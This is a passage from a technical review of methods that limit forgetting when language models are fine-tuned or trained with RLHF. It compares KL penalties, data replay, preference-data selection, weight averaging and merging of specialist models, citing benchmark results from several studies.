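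The KL penalty and a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity both worked fairly well here. The best result came from gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient of the protective examples. The differences between methods are uncertain because results varied widely across the six training runs.

Protection depended heavily on how closely the examples matched the behavior at risk. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. In the medical experiment, a larger and more varied set of safety examples worked better than the original 300.

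A simpler test gave a similar result for ordinary data mixing. The researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colors to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colors only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored only that word, while adding five often helped other categories too. Words for negative emotions, the category closest to the changed one, were the hardest to protect.

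## Mixing in other data and replaying earlier tasks

A KL penalty on prompts from an earlier task protects that task because the old prompts add gradients that oppose the damage. Adding other data to the training batches works for the same reason. The added data can take four forms:

| Added data | What it trains the model to do | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Predict the next token, as in pretraining | The original text or a substitute |
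| Prompts from other domains | Earn a reward in those domains too | A reward for each domain |
| Stored examples of earlier tasks | Repeat old answers or solve old problems again | The old data |
| Text the model generates itself | Keep its earlier predictions | A copy of the earlier model |

### Pretraining text during the reward step

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues combined PPO with ordinary pretraining, a method they called PPO-ptx. It adds one term to the usual reward with its KL penalty:

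γ · E[ log policy(t) ],

where t is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the added term. For each small batch, the training code calculates the reward gradient and the text gradient, multiplies the second by γ = 27.8, and adds the two.

The pretrained model is near a minimum of the loss on its pretraining text, so shifting a parameter by δ raises that loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. If the shift also raises the reward by gδ and the added term has weight γ, a simplified calculation gives a best shift of g/(γh). With g = 1 and γ = 1, a parameter with h = 4 moves by 0.25, while one with h = 0.1 would move by 10 if nothing else held it back. With the added term, the reward therefore mostly changes parameters that matter little for ordinary text. A KL penalty on customers' prompts instead restrains the parameters that matter for those prompts.

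The 175-billion-parameter models got these scores:

| Benchmark and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no worked examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation, no worked examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

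Mixing in pretraining data barely helped on DROP when the prompt had no examples. With four example passages, however, PPO-ptx came within 2 points of GPT-3, so most of the remaining loss in score probably came from the skill being suppressed rather than erased.

Both PPO models started from an SFT model trained for two passes through the example answers, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues published scores for a different SFT model, which was trained for 16 passes. The difference between the published SFT and PPO scores is therefore only a rough measure of how much damage the reward step did.

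Ouyang and colleagues ran two sweeps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare mixing in pretraining data with strengthening the KL penalty, using SQuADv2 and DROP as tests. In the first, they varied the mixing coefficient γ, and any value of 20 or more reversed the drops in score on both tests. Reward on validation prompts fell somewhat as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. In the second, they set γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, the drops in score remained, and reward fell sharply.

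The recovery in the first sweep seems to hold mainly for prompts with worked examples. On those prompts, the finished small model scored 58.3 on SQuADv2 with mixing and 48.1 without it, while GPT-3 scored 58.9. On prompts without examples, mixing raised the score only from 45.4 to 45.5, while GPT-3 scored 52.0. The benefit of mixing also weakened as training went on. When the researchers doubled the length of training, the small model's scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

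Mixing in pretraining text can also preserve behavior that developers want to change. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 31.2% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers were true. PPO raised this to 54.6%, but with PPO-ptx it was 29.7%. The largest model lost much less of the improvement, with 75.5% true answers after PPO and 71.2% after PPO-ptx.

### Substitutes for the original text

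Developers who start from an open model usually can't get its pretraining data. Two studies tested substitutes, but both used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to reward optimization.

In December 2025, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used public web text in place of the original, which they call approximate replay. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 examples of each. They trained small add-on matrices and tested the models on the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues had used. Some runs also had a KL penalty on the new task's examples. The table gives averages in points:

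| Web passages per training example | KL strength | Loss on the six benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| One | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| One | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Mixing in web text cut forgetting by about two-thirds with almost no effect on learning. Using three passages of web text per example reduced the loss only slightly further, to 4.6 points, and with seven the loss was 4.9. The gains on the new tasks are hard to interpret because the scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer in wording and meaning, and the models already scored about 81 out of 100 before training.

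The KL penalty worked much better here than in Chavan and colleagues' experiment with financial questions, where it preserved nothing, possibly because ordinary writing tasks depend on many of the same parameters as the benchmarks. The learning rate was fairly high, at 0.0001, so a lower one might have prevented some of the forgetting without replay.

Riemer and colleagues also tried text the model generated itself, but the samples weren't varied enough to help much. Marek, Cho and colleagues had more success in *Forgetting in Language Models* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To generate replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. Although it was an assistant model, it produced passages that resembled pretraining data, including the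 title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

Fine-tuning on Verilog alone lowered the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. A forward-KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of this loss, and so did the same penalty on text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, another open model. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

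A KL penalty stops changing the model once its predictions match the earlier model's. Next-token training on text from another source instead teaches the model to imitate that source. Marek and colleagues think this difference explains the extra forgetting.

This conflicts with Riemer and colleagues' finding that next-token training on substitute text helped. The two experiments differed greatly in the amount and kind of training, and Riemer and colleagues' models stood to lose far more without replay. A KL penalty on the replay text seems safer because it doesn't depend on how closely the substitute matches the original.

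### Replay with verifiable rewards

Combining several tasks in one reward step raises the problem of how much weight to give each. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose setting the weights automatically in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, first posted in October 2025. Their method, replay-enhanced capability preservation (RECAP), compares each objective's average loss over the last W training steps, μ, with its average over the W steps before that, μ′. The priority of an objective is

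μ′/μ + σ/(μ + μ′),

where σ measures how much the loss has varied around μ across both periods. With K objectives, the weight of each is

K × exp(priority/T) / (sum of exp(priority/T) over all objectives),

so the weights average 1. A higher temperature T makes them more equal, and the default is 5.

The aim is to stop putting effort into goals the model has already reached, such as answering in the required format. But with the default temperature, the weights barely differ once training settles down. For example, suppose the format loss is steady, giving it a priority of 1, while reasoning has stopped improving but still fluctuates, with a second term of 0.3, giving it a priority of 1.3. The weights are then 0.97 for format and 1.03 for reasoning.

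The rule can also give less weight to a skill that the model has started to lose. If a skill's loss doubles from 1 to 2 between the two periods, the first term is 0.5 and the second is about 0.24. Its priority is then about 0.74, which is lower than that of a skill whose loss hasn't changed.

In the larger of two experiments, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on the visual reasoning dataset ThinkLite-VL-70k. For replay, they added data on locating described objects in pictures (RefCOCO) and reading text in images. They used rewards to train on some of this data and imitation for the rest. The stored subset in the table was half the size of the reasoning dataset.

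| Method | LISA, marking described regions | OCRBenchv2, reading text | MMMU-Pro, academic questions | MathVerse, visual mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Mixed by dataset size | 66.8 | 37.6 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Mixed equally | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Stored subset | 64.8 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
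| Mixed equally, with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Every form of replay prevented most or all of the loss on LISA, a task that closely resembles RefCOCO. But models trained with the fixed mixtures or the stored subset scored lower on reading text than the model with no replay, although the added data covered that skill. They also gained less in reasoning, perhaps because fewer of their training examples were reasoning problems. Adding a KL penalty preserved text reading but reduced the reasoning gains further.

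RECAP avoided these losses and kept the full reasoning gains. It scored 4.7 points higher on MathVerse than the equal mixture, which used the same data and differed only in its weights. That gap is surprisingly large, since RECAP's weights usually stay close to 1. They can differ more early in training, when some rewards improve much faster than others, but repeated runs would show how much of the gap comes from reweighting.

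In the smaller experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards for every domain, the average score over six benchmarks was 51.5 with equal mixing, 52.9 with MoDoMoDo, and 55.6 with RECAP. MoDoMoDo uses a fixed mixture chosen with the help of many trial runs.

Replay also shortened the model's written reasoning, which none of these scores measure. In one comparison, a model trained only on reasoning data wrote about 67 words of reasoning per question, and a model trained with RECAP wrote about 27. Shorter reasoning takes less compute to generate, but it leaves less to read for users who want to check it.

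### Replay when distilling specialists into one model

Developers with many domains to cover can train on all their rewards at once, train on the domains in sequence, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-Cascade, or train separate specialists and combine them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, report that large developers increasingly take the last approach. They cite MiMo-V2-Flash, Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and a DeepSeek model, whose developers trained a specialist in each domain with reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to teach one model from all the specialists. They cite Tülu 3 and Qwen3 as examples of training on all the rewards together. Phan and colleagues add MiMo-VL, a vision model whose training combined checkable rewards with learned ones. It stayed close to its starting point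 on tests outside reasoning. Its developers didn't disclose how they balanced the data.

Wang and colleagues compared mixed-reward training with distillation on Qwen3-8B, using mixtures of three mathematics datasets. On harder competition problems outside the training data, the model trained on mixed rewards scored an average of 15.7 points below the original, and the distilled model 11.2 points below. Combining datasets therefore didn't prevent losses outside them, although these mixtures were narrow and the researchers hadn't tuned the balance. A smaller preliminary test with specialist teachers on the much larger Qwen3-235B did not show that the problem became minor.

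To reduce the losses, Wang and colleagues proposed base-preserving replay in November 2026. They first trained a specialist on GSM8K's school math problems, then distilled it into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. They added coding prompts to the distillation, and on these the original Qwen3-8B scored the student's tokens instead of the specialist. The method needs prompts from outside the specialist's subject but no prewritten answers, because the student writes the answers and the original model scores them based on how it would have continued them.

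Compared with plain distillation, replay improved five of eight scores outside the training data and lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 0.18 points. On AIME 2025, accuracy averaged over eight attempts rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's 65.8%. This is promising because the replay data contained code and the exam tests mathematics. But with 30 questions and eight attempts at each, the lead over the original model is only four correct answers out of 240.

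Broader training data had a clearer effect. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, distillation on GSM8K alone still left the student below its starting scores on harder problems. When the researchers took 10% of the data from OpenR1, a more varied mathematics dataset, the student outscored the original model on all five mathematics tests. This is good evidence that covering a skill directly helps, but weaker evidence that replay protects skills missing from the replayed data, since OpenR1 is also a mathematics dataset.

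### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

Developers can also limit forgetting by removing data. BALIGN, which Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* in August, gives each preference pair a risk score and trains with DPO only on the pairs that score lowest. The score adds up three measures after putting them on a common scale:

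- The reference margin is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token under the original model, minus the rejected answer's. A large margin in either direction counts as risky. For Llama 3.1 8B, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one.
- The length difference is the gap between the two answers' token counts.
- The similarity score measures how many distinctive words the pair shares with examples from tests of general ability.

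To test the measures, Kim and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by each one and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth. When they sorted by reference margin, training on the safest fifth lowered average scores on five tests of general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the riskiest fifth lowered them by 3.48. When they sorted by length difference, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Similarity didn't predict forgetting, but training on the pairs least similar to the tests taught the model more about the raters' preferences.

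Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with extreme margins either teach the model little or force it to overturn a strong existing preference. The second claim doesn't follow from the DPO loss, which depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The policy equals the reference when training starts, so every pair has the same weight regardless of its margin. The experiment supports using the margin as a warning sign, but why it works remains unclear.

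Training on less data accounts for most of BALIGN's protection. On the harmlessness part of the dataset, Llama lost 5.42 points of general ability when trained on every pair, 1.08 when trained on a random 5%, and 0.93 when trained on the 5% that BALIGN selected. BALIGN's larger advantage over random selection was in learning the preferences. The share of new pairs on which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability rose by 10.8 points with BALIGN, 7.0 with the random selection, and 8.7 with the full dataset. This tests whether the model can rank existing answers, so it doesn't show that the model writes better ones.

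### What replay costs

The main drawback is usually extra computation. Ouyang and colleagues used eight times as many pretraining passages as answers written by the policy, which doubled training time. With a ratio of four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With a ratio of 32, human ratings appeared to improve in early results, but training took several times as long. Even so, the PPO-ptx run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3.

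In supervised fine-tuning, adding ρ replay passages per training example multiplies the computation by about 1 + ρ if the passages are as long as the examples, so one passage per example doubles it. Riemer and colleagues estimate that a KL penalty on the new examples multiplies the computation for full fine-tuning by only 1.5, because the reference model makes predictions but doesn't need gradients. Replay in reinforcement learning can take more computation, since the model has to generate several new answers to each old prompt and the developer needs a way to score them.

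Replay can also shorten training by making a higher learning rate practical. A high learning rate finishes training in fewer steps but usually causes more forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' experiments with small models, replay prevented most of that forgetting, so the models learned the new data faster and kept more of what they had learned earlier.

A model may also lack the capacity for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they then taught it more Spanish, stronger replay protected its English only by limiting how much Spanish it learned. A model of the same size that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could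 matter in practice, but the researchers showed it only in very small models.

### Skills left out of the added data

Mixing in broad pretraining text can protect skills that developers didn't specifically choose. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the mixing weight on SQuADv2 and DROP, but mixing also recovered about two-thirds of the translation performance that the largest model had lost. It raised the model's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 74.3 to 80.7, above GPT-3's 78.1. The pretraining data probably included text relevant to both skills, which would explain the gains.

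Mixing can even restore a property of the model's whole output distribution. To test for bias, Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly a model divided its probability between two sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. They used entropy in bits, so an even split scores 1. GPT-3 averaged 0.410, PPO lowered this to 0.326, and PPO-ptx returned it to 0.413. But when an instruction to be polite and unbiased came before the sentences, the averages were 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx. Mixing undid the narrowing only on the plain sentences, which resemble pretraining text.

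The same limit probably applies to text that a model generates without a prompt. Marek and colleagues' samples looked like web documents. Such text contains few refusals, admissions of ignorance or replies to detailed instructions, so it may do little to protect these habits. Marek and colleagues tested only knowledge and common sense. Azarbal and colleagues found that matching examples mattered in a similar way when they tried to stop a model from agreeing with false claims.

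Training a model on two skills separately doesn't ensure it can use them together. Wang and colleagues distilled two specialist models, one for coding and one for reading long documents, into Qwen3-8B. The model improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44%, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Developers who want to preserve or improve such combinations may need to include examples of them, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

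## Averaging weights from before and after training

Replay mainly protects the skills that the added data exercise. Weight averaging needs no data from any skill. Developers train the model as usual, then move every parameter part of the way back toward its earlier value:

θ = (1 − a) × θ_before + a × θ_after.

If a parameter was 2.0 before reward optimization and 2.4 after it, a = 0.5 sets it to 2.2. Setting a to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Values in between give up some of the new behavior to keep more of the old abilities. Developers can try many values with little compute because none requires more training.

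### Why a blend of two models can work

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights it will later be averaged with. If training has not moved it far, both models may lie in the same region of low loss, with no area of high loss between them. By contrast, averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless network, because neurons in the same position compute different things.

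Suppose that the loss on the old skills is a simple bowl with the old model at the bottom, and that the loss on the new task is another bowl with the new model at the bottom. Moving a fraction a of the way then does a² of the damage to the old skills but achieves 1 − (1 − a)² of the improvement on the new task:

| a | Share of the damage | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
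| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |

An equal average of the two models keeps three-quarters of the improvement and a quarter of the damage. Averaging is less attractive if the damage grows in proportion to a, the trained model's weight in the average, and it can make the model worse at everything if a region of high loss separates the two models.

### Averaging compared with other remedies

Lin, Lin and colleagues carried out the main early comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023; conference version 2024). They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat conversations (SFT), then trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Their θ_before was the model after SFT, so averaging could not undo any damage from SFT itself.

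Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it. Others used PPO and DPO. As the reward rose, scores fell on French-to-English translation and on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Scores on a group of mostly common-sense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA) rose at first and then fell.

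They compared averaging with these remedies, among others:

| Remedy | How it limits the change | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training sooner | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 rounds |
| Weight regularization | Penalizes the absolute or squared change in the weights | Five strengths of each |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Trains small add-on matrices | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalizes differences from the earlier model's predictions | Three strengths |
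| KL penalty, with PPO only | Lowers the reward as the policy moves away | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |

Every remedy Lin and colleagues tested reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. When they plotted ability against reward, averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. A stronger KL penalty recovered part of the lost ability, but averaging recovered more at the same reward. They could not properly test a KL coefficient (β) below 0.05 because PPO collapsed.

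The comparison may not fully apply to on-policy training. To test the remedies with rejection sampling, the researchers ran the training loop once, stored the chosen answers, and retrained the starting model on them with each remedy. Training on stored answers can cause more forgetting than training on answers the model generates as it trains.

Of the other methods, replay came closest to averaging, doing better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The RLHF data contained 400 million tokens, and the largest amount of replay was four times as much, 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data. (The paper's figure of 0.03% matches 400 million tokens.) Ouyang and colleagues had used a higher ratio of pretraining text for PPO-ptx, so more replay might have changed the ranking, but it would also have taken more compute, while averaging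 takes almost none.

Lin and colleagues recommend a = 0.2, which they found reduced the losses without lowering the reward. By their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the change from RLHF. In the example with two bowls, it would lose 64% of the improvement, compared with 4% for a = 0.8. Their result would be easier to explain if 0.2 were the weight on the earlier model.

### Different ratios for different layers

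Lin and colleagues think averaging works by pooling what the two models rely on. In their simplified theory, each model uses n features of the input to choose an answer, the two models share m of them, and any feature can fail. If the two tasks are similar, averaging strengthens the evidence for the right answer by a factor of

√(2n / (n + m)).

The factor is 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't help. The researchers reasoned that the early layers of a language model, which process basic properties of words, serve many tasks and should benefit most from averaging.

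To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the old abilities and the reward. The same happened with PPO and DPO. This experiment is better evidence than the proof, because the theory describes a one-layer classifier.

Heterogeneous model averaging gives each of the three blocks of layers its own averaging ratio while holding the overall level of averaging fixed. It uses the ratios that make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model most probable. For all three training algorithms, the trade-off was better than with a single ratio. Dividing the layers into six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because having more ratios to adjust let the method fit the reward while losing skills the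 reward does not measure.

Ratios chosen to protect one skill may not protect others. When Lin and colleagues used AdaMerging, an existing method, to tune a separate ratio for each of the model's 26 layers on reading comprehension, the model did poorly on common sense.

They also applied their method to two larger models that other developers had trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on Gemma-7B).

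| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With layer-by-layer averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With layer-by-layer averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores rose, though none by more than 1.5 points. The comparison does not include the models' scores before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the loss from DPO the averaging reversed.

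### Averaging during training

Some methods average weights repeatedly during training. Elastic reset, which Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. It periodically resets the policy to that average, and the average to the starting model. Lin and colleagues tested a moving-average method based on this work and found that it gave a worse trade-off than averaging once at the end of training.

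WARP, a method introduced by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024, averages weights at three stages. During training, the KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy. WARP then merges several separately trained policies into one, moves the result part of the way back toward the starting model, and repeats the cycle. In tests on Gemma models, it achieved higher reward than ordinary training at a given KL divergence.

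The same year, Keming Lu and colleagues proposed online merging, which blends each reward update with the direction in which SFT had moved the model. They reported better overall performance than with standard optimizers across 14 benchmarks.

### Where averaging failed

In October 2025, Harmon and colleagues reported that averaging did not reliably reduce forgetting, which they measured question by question. They blended the weights of three 7-billion-parameter models with those of the checkpoints each had started from. Even a small share of the earlier weights severely damaged OpenThinker3, a model trained on reasoning examples. The blended model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Qwen2.5-Coder also got worse. The older OpenThinker improved slightly overall at one setting but still forgot a moderate number of answers.

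The result surprised Harmon and colleagues because earlier theory suggested that related models tend to share a low-loss region. They suspect that long training had moved the weights too far, though they did not measure the distance. OpenThinker3's repetitive text fits this explanation, since a region of high loss between the two models would be expected to produce it. The team also notes that successful merges often combine eight or more models, while theirs combined two.

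Their study does not directly contradict Lin and colleagues' results. The three models were trained with SFT or further pretraining rather than reward optimization, probably on far more data than Lin and colleagues used.

### Merging specialists or training on everything at once

In 2026, two groups tested merging on models trained with reinforcement learning. Both trained five specialists from one starting model, in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. The simplest way to merge them adds up their weight changes:

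θ = θ_before + λ × (sum of the five changes).

With one specialist, λ equals a. With five, λ = 0.2 gives the plain average, which shrinks each specialist's change to a fifth of its size.

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared merging against joint reinforcement learning on all five domains and against on-policy distillation from the specialists. *To Mix or To Merge* made a similar comparison, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after SFT. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for the first two rows and nine for the third. The "specialists" column uses each specialist's scores only in its own domain.

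| Study and model | Before | Specialists | Plain average | Best merge | Joint training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 57.0 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion | 42.0 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion | 48.0 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |

The plain average kept between a sixth and a half of the specialists' gains, while the best merges kept nearly all of those gains or exceeded them. The best merges were chosen using the same benchmarks, which slightly favors merging. Even so, one set of weights can hold most of what five specialists learned.

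Neither merging nor joint training was consistently better on average, but their results differed by domain. Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes for mathematics and science partly aligned, and that training in either domain helped the other. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2% on AIME 2026 after joint training, compared with 39.9% for the mathematics specialist. The weight changes for instruction following were nearly perpendicular to the rest, and training in the other domains did little to improve it. At λ = 0.6, the merged models kept only about 60% of the specialists' gains on the instruction-following test IFBench.

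Joint training takes less compute than merging if the specialists still have to be trained, but once they exist, merging takes only minutes. For Wu and colleagues' smaller model, joint training took 3,042 GPU-hours, while training the five specialists took 5,220. *To Mix or To Merge* also compared 1,000 steps of joint training, which averaged 61.2, with merging five specialists trained for 200 steps each, which averaged 57.0.

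All of these experiments used checkable rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) adds some evidence on learned rewards, though only for joint training. Training on mathematics and chat prompts together, with one reward model scoring both, kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

#### Effects on untrained skills

Merging can restore a skill that weakened in one specialist model. In Wu and colleagues' smaller model, training on instruction following alone lowered the score on a test of tool use from 63.9 to 54.1. The merged model, which included the tool-use specialist's weight changes, scored 71.8, almost as high as that specialist.

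The researchers also gave the 4-billion-parameter models two tests from outside all five domains, one of factual recall and one of reasoning over long documents. The merged, jointly trained and distilled models all scored at least as high as the starting model. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, all three solved about as many problems as the starting model, so merging neither widened nor noticeably narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

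A large λ damaged a behavior that no reward tested. Wu and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model in a mode where it should answer without first writing out a long reasoning trace. At small values of λ, it almost always did. At λ = 1, about 66% of its answers contained a trace, and the average answer length was 7,334 tokens, up from 2,042 at λ = 0.3. Accuracy rose over the same range, so developers who looked only at accuracy would have chosen a model that usually wrote out its reasoning in this mode.

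Another untrained skill is judging whether a piece of reasoning supports a correct answer, and joint training harmed it more than merging did. *To Mix or To Merge* had models judge their own solutions in four domains. The starting model averaged 83.3, the merged model 82.3 and the jointly trained model 58.1. Some of the jointly trained model's drop may come from a change in the format of its replies, because the scoring treated any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection.
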